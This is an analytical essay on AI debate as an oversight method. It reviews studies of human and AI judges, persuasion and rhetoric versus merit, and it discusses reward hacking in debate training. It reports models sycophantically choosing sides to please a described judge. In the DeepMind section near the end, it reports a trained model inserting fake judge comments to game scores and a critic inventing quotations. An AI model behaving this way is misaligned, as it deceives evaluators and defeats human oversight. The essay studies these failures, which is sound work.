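In Baig and colleagues' study, agreement among confident preferences rose by nine points after discussion, from 59% to 68%, but agreement over all preferences fell by four points. The paper emphasises a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, which compares everyone's preferences before discussion with only the confident ones afterwards.

Discussion more clearly changed how well confidence predicted agreement. Before discussion, confident preferences matched the other pair's 59% of the time and the rest about 52%, so a researcher's confidence was a weak guide to whether others would agree. Afterwards the figures were 68% and about 44%. Discussion may therefore make confidence informative without improving the average verdict. This is plausible, since someone who is still sure after hearing a colleague's objections has had their judgment tested in a way that someone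 working alone has not.

This could happen in two ways. The researchers may have improved their scoring of the proposals they understood best. Or they may have kept the same scores but learned which of their opinions were unreliable, and become less confident in those. To find out, one could take the preferences that researchers held confidently after discussion and check how the same researchers had ranked those proposals beforehand. If the earlier rankings already matched the other pair's 68% of the time, discussion only taught the researchers which of their opinions to doubt.

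Both possibilities would help a board that can postpone a decision when its advisers are unsure. They would help less when a decision cannot wait, because only about a fifth of the comparisons after discussion involved strong confidence.

### How much weight the figures can bear

The 68% comes from only 58 comparisons, so the nine-point rise is about as large as the standard error of the difference, and chance could easily explain it. The same is true of the four-point fall over all preferences. The 24-point gap between confident preferences and the rest is harder to attribute to chance, but the same researchers and proposals recur across comparisons, which makes the evidence weaker than the same number of independent comparisons would provide.

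One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons and agreed with the other pair 62% of the time. Another supplied seven and agreed every time. Without those seven, overall agreement would be about 64%.

Baig and colleagues also tested whether averaging partners' scores could achieve the same effect as discussion. They took the preferences that researchers had held confidently before discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's. Agreement with the other pair was 57%, no better than the 59% without averaging. They conclude that discussion added something that was not in the separate scores. This may be right, but the comparison is slightly uneven. The 57% comes from researchers who were confident before discussion, while the 68% comes from those who were confident afterwards, when they had already had a chance to back down. The averaged result also rests on only 44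 comparisons.

Filtering had a larger effect. When Baig and colleagues counted only confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points, agreement rose to 83%, on 18 comparisons. They used the same filter to choose the 92 pairs of proposals in their benchmark, most of which combine proposals from different sets. They estimate that experienced researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time. Each of these pairs was chosen because one expert saw a large difference and was sure of it, so we should not expect the same agreement about two proposals picked at random, or about the last two novels on a prize shortlist.

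Baig and colleagues also tested the filter on the same ratings they used to build the benchmark, which tends to make a filter look better than it is. Four of the researchers rated another 24 sets of proposals, produced in a slightly different way, and agreed much less. The team left those ratings out because they thought the data was of lower quality. They may be right, but agreement would also be low if the method worked less well the second time.

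### What the researchers disagreed about

The discussions in *TASTE* are also valuable because Baig and colleagues recorded them. An AI model summarised 129 disagreements, drew up a list of causes and assigned each disagreement to one of them.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share | What argument can do |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Settle it by pointing to the text |
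| One did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Mostly settle it by producing the work |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Show that the text is unclear |
| It was unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% | Settle it if someone can state the rule |
| They expected different experimental results | 23% | Supply evidence, but the experiment has to decide |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | Show where they differ |
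| Other causes | 19% | Varies |

The first four causes account for 37% of the disagreements. Citing passages can resolve most of these, and a person who has misread a page will usually admit it on seeing the page again. Two editors could settle a disagreement this way if one had missed that the narrator of a chapter was lying.

Disagreements about what an experiment will show are different, because they have a correct answer that nobody knows yet. Argument can still help. One researcher may know that a similar technique failed last year, and hearing this may lower the other's expectations. The same is true when the appliance maker's advisers disagree about how many customers will buy an oven online. If they can't agree, each can write down a forecast to check against later sales.

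Argument helps least when two people weigh the same merits differently. In one of the recorded discussions, a researcher ranked a plan first because it was a simple check that other work could build on. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another plan. They understood each other and agreed to disagree, although she softened her view enough to give both plans a 3. An agreed rule, such as a funder's announcement that novelty counts double, could end such a dispute. But that rule would come from the funder's purposes, and editors at different publishing houses may have good reason to follow different rules.

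If discussion could correct more than a third of the disagreements, it is puzzling that overall agreement did not rise. The sample may be too small to show a modest gain. Each pair may also have corrected its misreadings but then drifted toward one member's priorities, which cancelled the gain. Or the AI model may have sorted the disagreements badly. It had only the reasons that people gave aloud, and it is easier to tell a colleague that you missed a paragraph than that you don't share their priorities.

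### AI judges on the same proposals

Baig and colleagues gave the 92 pairs to 19 AI models. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with the estimated 77% for people. The worst scored 41%, and nearly all the models scored within the range that guessing would produce. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The comparison also favours people somewhat, because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not.

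With only 92 pairs, a score below 50% can be bad luck, but it can also reflect a consistent preference that the researchers do not share. There is some evidence of such a preference. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that combined proposals from different sets, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs with both proposals from the same set. On those 18, the models tended to pick the proposal that better answered the question, although they and the researchers had been instructed to ignore this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

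Baig and colleagues also asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' judgements of importance closely tracked their own preferences but were only weakly related to the researchers' preferences. Their judgements of novelty tracked the researchers' preferences but hardly affected the models' own. So these models could partly recognise a quality the researchers seem to have valued, but gave it almost no weight. This is more like the dispute between the two researchers who agreed to differ than a misreading.

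The order of presentation also mattered. When Baig and colleagues swapped the two proposals, the probability given to each one changed by an average of 25 percentage points for the most sensitive model and four for Fable 5. Some of this was inconsistency unrelated to order. When the models saw the same pair again in the same order, the most sensitive model's answers still moved by 16 points, and Fable 5's moved by four, as much as when the order changed. Models that were more sensitive to order also tended to be less accurate. Anyone using an AI judge for a debate should therefore run it several times in each order and treat a verdict that changes with the order as inconclusive.

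AI models do much better when experimental results can show who was right. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open problems in AI development. They designed experiments, saw the results and tried again. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the scores of the best human attempts with less than half as much computing. It is newer than the models Baig and colleagues tested, and improving an experiment is a different skill from deciding which project deserves support. Still, the contrast suggests that the poor scores on *TASTE* do not come from a general inability to think about research. A "wrong" choice of proposal on *TASTE* means only that the model disagreed with a few researchers, with no experimental result to show who was right.

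### When the speakers must win

Everyone in these discussions was free to change their mind. A reviewer could say she had misread a table, and a researcher could tell a colleague he respected her choice but keep his own. Debaters have to defend their side, which could make argument either more or less useful.

Debate might help correct misreadings. One of the reviewers whom Gallo and colleagues surveyed complained that panel members were "too polite and unwilling to offer frank opinions of weak proposals". An opponent who wants to win a debate has a strong reason to look for mistakes such as an unread paragraph or a missing lease. The debater who made the mistake has less reason to admit it than a colleague would, but the judge can check the text.

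Debate is likely to be worse than discussion between research partners at resolving disagreements about how much weight each quality deserves. A researcher who prefers novel work will usually say so, and her partner can allow for it. A debater will argue for whichever weighting favours his side, and may argue for the opposite one in the next debate. If he knows that the judge loves long novels, he will present patience as the mark of a serious reader. The judge may then become more confident in her verdict without moving any closer to agreement with judges who have other tastes.

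The most promising result in *TASTE* also depends on honesty. Confidence became informative when people reported their own doubts after hearing a colleague's. Two debaters will both sound certain, so their confidence is uninformative, and an experimenter would have to ask the judge instead. The judge could give a verdict and a confidence level before the debate, as the ICML reviewers in effect did with their scores, and again afterwards. If the confident verdicts then match those of outside experts more often than before, the debate has made the judge's confidence more informative, as discussion may have done for the researchers.

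The outside experts should not have heard the debate, as with any measure of held-out agreement. Comparing the verdicts of two judges who heard separate debates would be a weaker test, because AI debaters that are copies of one model may give much the same speeches in both.

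## What happens when AI systems debate contested and subjective questions

Two groups of researchers have asked judges for a verdict and a confidence level before and after an AI debate. They used questions that people often get wrong but have known answers, so they could check whether debate moved judges toward the truth. A third experiment used moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, where no such check was possible.

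### Pandemic claims and opposed judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people in the United States with opposing views about COVID-19. Half accepted mainstream science, and the other half thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Both groups judged fact-checked claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

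In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true. They could cite web pages that ranged from scientific papers to misinformation, and the judge could question both. In consultancy, a single copy of the same model advised the judge.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Accuracy before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63% → 56% | 64% → 71% |
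| Sceptical | 59% → 64% | 62% → 69% |
| All | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |

Debate beat consultancy by ten points overall, though its five-point advantage among sceptics could be chance. Much of the benefit went to judges who were right to begin with, and the opposing debater seems to have done more to keep them right than to correct judges who were wrong. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 23% of their consultancy sessions and 9% of their debate sessions. Among judges who began wrong but very confident, 33% changed to the right answer after a debate and 42% after consultancy, though this difference could also be chance.

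The comparison is less reliable because Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges at random. All 68 did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The chosen judges knew little more about the claims at the start, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

The judges' general views also had little effect on their first answers. Sceptics began with nearly the same accuracy as everyone else, perhaps because someone who trusts masks may not know how cloth compares with surgical material. The experiment therefore provides only limited evidence about whether debate can overcome a strong opinion.

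GPT-4o judged the debates with 70% accuracy, about the same as people. Its accuracy rose to between 77% and 79% when the researchers gave it the age, politics and pandemic beliefs of one of the human judges. It is unclear why this helped. The model matched that person's verdicts no more often with these details (66% of the time) than without them (68%). A model told to judge as a devoted reader of long novels might likewise not judge as such a reader would.

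On climate claims, which only AI judges assessed, a wrong consultant sharply lowered accuracy and debate gave steadier results.

### People and AI judges on unfamiliar science

For their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues chose topics that few people know much about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or merely lost interest in researching them. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 people judged the debates.

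Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Among the 80 who had a consultant, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The debate group's gain in accuracy probably didn't come from people being confused into guessing. Because the group started below 50%, guessing would also have raised its accuracy, but about half of the 38 people who began with the right answer would have switched to the wrong one. Only four did, while nineteen people switched from wrong to right. Still, 58% is a modest score when there are only two possible answers, and with groups this small, the final nine-point lead over consultancy could be chance.

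Verdicts given with high confidence after a debate were more often right. Across everyone who judged a debate in this way, including those who went on to discuss it with others, 61% of verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. Discussing the debate afterwards did not make people more accurate, and panels of three copies of one AI model became less accurate when they had to agree.

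The AI judges started from a very different position.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2's gain and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. The paper's title states that humans correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. This describes the changes fairly, but most of the models had much less to correct. Carro and colleagues point out that the facts were probably in the models' training data. Even Claude Sonnet 4 finished about 20 points ahead of the humans.

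To get AI judges that started out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or a false opinion about each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, but made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5.2. The instructions told each judge to answer from its assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave it strong reasons, so a model that kept a false opinion may only have been following the first instruction.

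### Debating moral dilemmas

Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of the 2026 study because changing a judge's mind about one would not show that the judge had improved. A year earlier, several of the same researchers had used such questions to study whether a model argues better for a side it agrees with, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). In most earlier experiments, the "liar" was the debater assigned the wrong answer. But a debater that believes the wrong answer is not lying, and might defend it as well as an honest opponent defends the truth.

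The researchers began with 300 questions. Most were moral scenarios, and 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question several times, told them not to be neutral, and treated each model's most frequent answer as its prior opinion. Then they reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

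This was a sensible way to find stable opinions, but it also removed the dilemmas that were difficult for the models. Some of the remaining questions are hardly dilemmas, such as whether a judge should take a large bribe or whether to mock a stranger who cannot reach the top shelf in a shop.

Each model debated each of the others. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model. The researchers used two speaking orders.

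- In simultaneous debates, neither debater saw the other's speech until both had finished the round. Each model defended both sides of every question, and the judge read each debate twice, with the speeches in opposite orders.
- In sequential debates, one model chose a side and spoke first in each round. The other took the opposite side and could read each speech before answering it.

They also ran a consultancy condition, with two rounds of questions from the judge.

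### Choosing a side to please the judge

Before each sequential debate or consultancy, Carro and colleagues described the judge to a model and asked which side it wanted to defend. They wrote the descriptions to clash with the model's own opinion. In one case, the model had put duty before revenge, so they described the judge as a vindictive person who approved of vigilantes.

When the judge was described as vindictive, all four models often abandoned their opinion and argued for the side that such a judge would like. They rarely did so without a description of the judge. The description was false, since the researchers had told the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, only to be analytical and objective.

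Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The instructions made winning the goal, so the debaters were doing roughly what the researchers had asked. Their behavior is still a problem for debate in its original form, in which debaters choose their own answers. If both debaters know that an editor loves long family novels, each has a reason to call this one good. Their agreement would then be better evidence of the editor's taste than of the book's merit. An experimenter could prevent this by assigning the sides and hiding the judge's tastes.

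In all but one of the pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the sequential debates. This is unsurprising, since no one answers the final speech. An unanswered claim that a promise matters more than a law is harder for a judge to discount than an unanswered claim about a lease the judge can read.

### Why models won with their own opinions

Models won more often when defending their own opinion, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

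A simpler explanation is that the four models seem to have agreed about most of these questions. When a scenario set obeying the law against keeping a promise, for example, they consistently put the law first. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, came from the same kind of training and may well have agreed with them. If so, a model defending its own opinion was usually defending the side that the judge already favoured, or the side that anyone would find easier to defend, such as refusing the bribe.

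To tell whether a debater does better because it is arguing sincerely or because its side is easier to argue, researchers would need questions on which the debaters disagree. Suppose o3's own answer to some dilemma is that a promise should come first, and GPT-4o's is that it should not. If sincerity helps, o3 should do better than its general skill would predict when arguing for the promise, and GPT-4o should do better than predicted when arguing against it.

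The researchers also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare pairs of arguments. Each pair contained one model's arguments for and against its own opinion on a question, and GPT-5-chat was not told which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the debating model's opinion as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Those arguments were also slightly more aggressive toward the opponent.

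This seems paradoxical, since those arguments tended to lose. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and so produces more elaborate accounts, though they are unsure whether this applies to AI. The easy-side explanation also works here. Someone who advises against a bribe barely needs evidence, while someone who recommends taking it has to find examples and anticipate objections. The speech for taking the bribe can be more impressive and still lose because the judge thinks its conclusion is wrong. Likewise, the debater with the worse case about a novel might give the better speech, so a judge can't assess the book just by grading the speeches.

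### A steady judge and a dominant debater

As judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually chose the same side of a question, whichever model defended it. On average, it chose the side it favored in 78% of its verdicts in consultancy, 86% in sequential debates and 85% in simultaneous ones. Every model defended both sides equally often, yet o3 won just over 70% of its simultaneous debates, beating Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time, GPT-4o 69% and Claude Sonnet 4 61%.

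The first result suggests that the question determined the verdict, and the second suggests that the debater did. Both can be true, for example in 20 debates about one dilemma before a judge who leans toward "yes".

1. The stronger debater argues for "yes" in ten debates and wins all ten.
2. In the other ten, she argues for "no" and wins four.
3. She has won 14 of 20, or 70%.
4. The judge has chosen "yes" in the first ten debates and in six of the others, which makes 16 of 20, or 80%.

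If the judge's leaning alone had decided the outcomes, the judge would have chosen "yes" every time and each debater would have won half the debates. If the debaters' skill alone had decided them, the stronger debater would have won every debate and the judge would have chosen each side half the time.

The consistency figures are less impressive than they sound, because even a judge who tossed a coin would favour one side a little by luck. Coin tosses would score about 64% on average with the eight verdicts per question in consultancy, and about 58% with the 24 per question in simultaneous debates.

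The win rate limits how much the judge's leaning can have affected o3's debates. A debater who argues each side equally often and wins 70% of the time must win at least 40% of its debates from the less favoured side, even if it never loses from the other. So o3 often won from the side the judge usually rejected. The 85% figure also covers the debates between the other three models, which were more evenly matched.

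Carro and colleagues interpret the judge's consistency as a sign of its prior opinions. They may be right, but they never asked for its opinion before a debate. A judge that rejects the bribe every time might have a bias against bribery, or might be responding each time to better arguments against it. The win rate, which measures persuasiveness, is just as ambiguous, because o3 may have persuaded the judge by raising considerations that the other models missed or by writing more forcefully.

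For the same reasons, neither figure measures accuracy. A judge can be consistently wrong, and a debater can win with bad arguments. When a debater wins from both sides of a question, this shows only that the judge has answered both yes and no. If the question has a right answer, one of those verdicts was wrong, but the win rate does not show which.

### Readers who already agree

Before anyone had tested AI debate on contested questions, researchers found evidence that people reward debaters who share their views. Durmus and Cardie (2019) collected 67,315 debates from debate.org for *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, which first appeared in 2018. Members of the website debated each other in writing, and other members voted on who had done better.

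One study tried to predict which debater each liberal or conservative reader would give more points to in political debates between a liberal and a conservative. Always guessing the more common result was right 51% of the time. Predictions based on features of the language, such as politeness and rhetorical questions, were right 60% of the time. Predictions based only on whether the reader shared a debater's ideology were right 80% of the time, and adding the language features raised this to 82%.

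The gap between 60% and 80% makes the arguments seem less important than they were. A prediction based on language has to be the same for everyone who read a debate, and readers often disagreed, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 75%. The language features included counts of links and question marks but did not measure whether an argument was sound. Readers could also see the debaters' profiles, so some may have voted for an ally without being persuaded.

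Shared beliefs were less decisive in debates about religion, where Durmus and Cardie looked only at readers who had changed their minds. Sharing a debater's religious outlook predicted 65% of these readers' choices, and the debaters' language predicted the same percentage. What debaters write may matter more when people's opinions are open to change.

### AI judges and questions of taste

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five AI models on questions that divide people. One hundred were about taste in areas like art, food and travel, for example whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music.

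When answering directly, the models could call a question debatable and often did. They were much less even-handed as judges, usually picking a winner after reading a case for each side or a three-round debate, even though they could declare a tie. In one example, a model that might have been expected to stay neutral favoured watching sport on television because it was more convenient.

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the models' neutrality is partly a facade. That may be too harsh, because someone can think that the choice between live and recorded music is purely a matter of taste and still find one essay about it better than another. Researchers would have to ask a judge for its own opinion again after the debate to find out whether it has taken a side.

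They also found that the share of ties depended on which model was judging and hardly at all on which models were debating. They infer that judges stick to their initial stance. But a judge could declare a tie in one debate out of ten, regardless of who was debating, and still pick different winners in the other nine when the debaters changed, so the result is compatible with o3's success.

Models tend to call questions debatable, which also casts some doubt on the prior opinions in the moral dilemma experiment. Carro and colleagues did not let their models be neutral, so some of those opinions may only be the side a model picked because it had to choose.

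Radharapu and colleagues knew how a group of people had split on some of the questions. The more decisive an AI judge was, the less its verdicts matched that split. This is another reason to ask the judge how a group of good critics would split over a novel.

### From dilemmas to novels and plans

None of these experiments used a novel or a business plan. Those whose questions had known answers apply best to the factual parts of a plan. If the appliance maker's adviser is wrong about the leases, an opponent can keep the adviser from talking the board out of a correct figure. Both studies with human judges suggest this protection is worth having.

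The outcome is harder to predict for the rest of the plan, or for the family novel. A moral dilemma fits into two or three sentences, and an AI model's training data will have included many like it. A model may have no settled opinion of a novel published last month. That could make it more responsive to good arguments, but also easier for a strong debater to mislead. Critics' opinions of *Huckleberry Finn* would already be in the training data, so a model's verdict on that book might be as hard to change as its view of bribery.

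Carro and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which all four models gave steady answers. Two good editors disagree about the family novel, so an AI judge would probably be less consistent about it than about the dilemmas, and the debater's skill would then have more influence on the verdict.

Their method would still be useful for such a book. An experimenter could ask an AI judge for its opinion of the novel, have two debaters argue simultaneously, and then have them swap sides. If the stronger debater won from both sides, the verdict would be worthless as a judgment of the book. If the novel won no matter who defended it, the verdict might still reflect a taste the judge already had, so the experimenter would still need to check held-out agreement.

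## Whether rhetorical skill wins over merit

A debater who defends the family novel may win because the novel is good, because she argues better than her opponent, or because of how the arguments were presented. Merit means how far the reasons for a verdict outweigh the reasons against it when properly weighed. Skill is a debater's general ability to convince judges, whichever side she defends. Presentation covers features such as tone, length and speaking order, which add no reasons. The judge sees only the debate, which mixes all three.

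### A model of merit and skill

A simple model can show when a better debater beats a better case. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. A log-odds value of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, 1 means about 73% and −1 means about 27%.

log-odds that the novel's defender wins = merit gap + skill gap

The merit gap is positive if the reasons favour the novel, and the skill gap is positive if its defender is the better debater. Tone and length count as skill here, because the debater chooses them. Speaking order would need its own term, but an experimenter can cancel its effect by running each debate in both orders.

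Suppose the merits slightly favour the novel, with a gap of 0.5, and one debater is better than the other by 1.5.

| Who defends the novel | Log-odds | Novel's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger debater | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 | 88% |
| The weaker debater | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 | 27% |

The novel usually loses when the stronger debater attacks it, even though the merits favour it. If the debaters then swap sides, averaging the novel's log-odds of winning across the two debates gives 0.5, which is the merit gap alone. Averaging its two win rates instead gives 57%, which understates its lead, since it would win 62% of debates between equally skilled debaters.

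Swapping works badly when the skill gap is very large. With a gap of 5, the novel wins 99.6% of debates when the stronger debater defends it and 1.1% when the weaker one does. The average is 50.3%, so an experimenter would need thousands of debates to notice that the merits favour either side. Matching the debaters from the start is better, for example by using two copies of one model.

Neither method helps if one side is easier to argue well. Two debaters, Clara and Daniel, could each have one level of strength when defending novels and another when attacking them.

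1. When Clara defends the novel, the log-odds are the merit gap, plus her defence, minus Daniel's attack.
2. When Daniel defends it, they are the merit gap, plus his defence, minus Clara's attack.
3. The average is the merit gap plus half the difference between their combined defence and their combined attack.

Swapping sides isolates merit only if the pair is as good at defending as at attacking. Attacking may well be easier, since a debater can quote a clumsy sentence but cannot quote the cumulative effect of 400 pages. If that makes attacking easier by 1.0 for both debaters, the average falls from 0.5 to −0.5, and the novel wins only 38% of evenly matched debates. Many of the moral dilemmas that Carro and colleagues used, such as the one about the bribe, probably had the same problem. Swapping also wouldn't remove the effect of a judge's dislike of long novels.

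An experimenter could estimate how much easier it is to attack a book than to defend it by running debates about books on which critics broadly agree, half of them admired and half not. If the attackers win more than half of these debates, attacking is probably easier. But correcting other results by this estimate assumes that the advantage is the same for every book, and a long, slow novel gives an attacker more to criticize than a short, lively one.

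### Strong topics before live audiences

In *Winning on the Merits*, Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues (2017) tried to separate content from style in 118 debates held by Intelligence Squared, an American series in which panels of experts argue about a public issue. The audience votes before and after, and the side that gains more support wins. This partly allows for prior opinion, since a side gets no credit for supporters it already had. Many results are close; in 30% of an overlapping set of 108 debates, the two sides' gains differed by less than ten percentage points (*Conversational flow in Oxford-style debates*, 2016).

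Wang and colleagues used software to divide each debate into an average of about 14 topics. In a debate on abolishing the death penalty, one topic was the execution of innocent people. A statistical model then inferred whether each topic was strong or weak for each side, based on the kinds of language that winners and losers tended to use.

The model that combined language features with topic strengths correctly predicted the winner in 73.7% of debates outside its training data. A model with the same language features but no topic strengths was correct in 66.1%, and one that used only applause and laughter was correct in 58.5%. The improvement from 66.1% to 73.7% is nine more correct predictions out of 118 debates.

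The model rated 59.5% of topics as strong for the winning side and 54.5% as strong for the losing side. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had fitted the model to the results of the same debates. In a better check, three people who did not know the results rated topics from 20 debates. Among topics that made sense as a single subject, they rated 44.4% as strong for the winners and 30.1% as strong for the losers. Their agreement was low, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but all three found more strong topics on the winning side.

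Wang and colleagues conclude that content affects who wins, and they seem to be right. It is less clear that the winners deserved to win, because by a "strong" topic they mean a persuasive one. In debates about the death penalty, for example, the execution of innocents helps opponents, and the gory details of a murder help supporters. Gory details can move an audience without being a good reason to support the death penalty. A strong topic may therefore increase the difference in merit between the two sides, or it may just make one side easier to argue. The raters also read the arguments as the debaters had made them, so a skilful speaker could have made a topic look strong.

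Choosing the topic is a skill. When winners changed the subject, they moved to a topic that was strong for them 61% of the time, compared with 54% for losers. A debater who keeps returning to the novel's slow chapters may win on content, but only because they steered the judge away from the ending.

### Warm pitches and weak companies

Researchers can compare how persuasively start-up founders pitch with what later happens to their companies. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma (2025) collected 1,139 videos that founders had made to apply to five American accelerators, programmes that invest a small fixed sum in young companies. Most of the videos lasted one to two minutes. Software scored the founders' facial expressions, voices and words, and the researchers combined the scores into one measure of warmth and enthusiasm. The measure mostly reflects voice, since an excited tone has a weight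 of 0.91 and a happy face only 0.08.

The accelerators funded 8.5% of applicants. Each standard deviation of warmth in a pitch was associated with a three-percentage-point higher chance of funding, and the warmest fifth of pitches were funded about twice as often as the coldest fifth (12.3% against 6.1%). Controlling for the founders' education and experience, in case better founders are also better speakers, reduced the effect only from 3.0 points to 2.6.

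Among companies that had received early funding, those with warmer pitches did worse. Each additional standard deviation of warmth was associated with roughly 15% fewer employees, a nine-percentage-point lower chance of raising more venture capital, and a four-percentage-point lower chance of still having a working website. These estimates come from only 132 to 174 companies.

In UBC Sauder's *Pitch perfect* (2025), Hu says the result "comes down to a selection problem." Such a problem can arise even if warmth harms no company's business. Suppose applicants' merit is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and an investor adds three points for a warm pitch and funds every company that scores at least 9. A company with a flat pitch then needs a merit of 9, so the funded ones average 9.5. A company with a warm pitch needs only 6, so the funded ones average 8. The warm companies in the portfolio are worse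 on average, although warmth was unrelated to merit among the applicants.

This is good evidence that investors overvalue delivery, but not proof. If companies with flat pitches were all either excellent or hopeless, an investor who judged every company correctly would fund only the excellent ones, and those would outperform the other companies the investor funded. Hu and Ma acknowledge that their interpretation depends on assumptions of this kind.

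Hu and Ma also ran an experiment in which 102 business students watched up to ten pitches each, with rewards for investing well. Warmer pitches made the students more likely to invest and more optimistic about the company's survival. Hu and Ma attribute 82% of the bias to false beliefs and 18% to a liking for warm pitches.

The 82% figure compares the students' beliefs with the companies' actual survival, so part of the students' measured error comes from the poor record of funded companies with warm pitches. In the students' own choices, a one-standard-deviation increase in a pitch's warmth raised the chance of investing by 12.5 percentage points, or by 6.7 points with beliefs held constant. By these figures, beliefs explain about half of the effect.

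The distinction matters for debate because an opponent can correct a false belief. If a confident speech leads the board to overestimate online sales, the other debater can produce the sales figures. Figures won't help if the board simply likes confident speakers, and it would be better to give the board a transcript. AI debaters usually argue in writing, which removes the face and voice but leaves the wording, and wording also mattered to the accelerators. Warm language improved a company's chances, while talk about ability lowered them, which is surprising if investors want able founders.

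### Training a critic to win

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an August 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, reports that AI debaters can learn tricks of presentation when training rewards them for winning. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge scores a model's answers and training reinforces whatever scored well. Reward hacking means getting high scores by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of doing the task well.

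The task was competition mathematics. In the ordinary condition, a model playing Alice wrote a solution and a weaker model judged it. In the debate condition, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge voted. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes that accepted her answer, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in a third condition, where they trained the model on them directly.

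| Source of the training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training on the judge's scores and training on true answers, though this was a gain of only two percentage points. The larger benefit was that Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak when she trained with Bob. Without him, her accuracy fell while the judge's scores kept rising. She learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and these appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. She did not learn to do this when Bob was present.

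*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes early experiments without a word limit, in which Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited his visible text to between 50 and 150 words, though he could still reason privately at any length. He still used bold type and capitals and told the judge that solutions contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Telling him to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because he earned more reward by opposing them.

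This worries the researchers less than it might, because a developer would keep only Alice's first answer and discard Bob. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

The merit-and-skill model partly supports them. Training rewards Alice for solutions that score better than her others. If Bob attacks every solution equally well, he lowers all the scores but leaves the right solutions ahead. Suppose a right solution has a merit of 1 and a wrong one −1. Against a harmless Bob, the right solution wins 73% of the votes and the wrong one 27%. If Bob's attack subtracts 6 from each, they win only 0.7% and 0.1%. After eight votes, both will usually score zero, so Alice has almost nothing to learn from. This may be why accuracy collapsed when Bob could write as much as he liked.

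But Bob would find some novels easier to attack than others. A hundred slow pages are easy for him to criticize, whether or not the ending depends on them. A model trained against him might learn to write novels with nothing to object to, and such novels can be very dull.

The researchers also tried rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict. Bob could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when that was his only task, but he was slow to learn to convince the judge. So a critic can be right about a work but lack the skill to persuade a judge of it.

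### A stronger judge as a stand-in for the truth

The DeepMind researchers detected reward hacking by comparing the judge's scores with Alice's accuracy. If Alice had been writing short stories, they would have seen only the rising scores. They would not have known when to stop training, or whether a 100-word limit on Bob produced better stories than a 500-word limit.

Some failures would still be obvious, such as a story that impersonated the judge or a critic who always won. A gradual drift toward ornate prose would be harder to recognise as a failure, because the style might raise scores either by fooling the judge or by actually being better.

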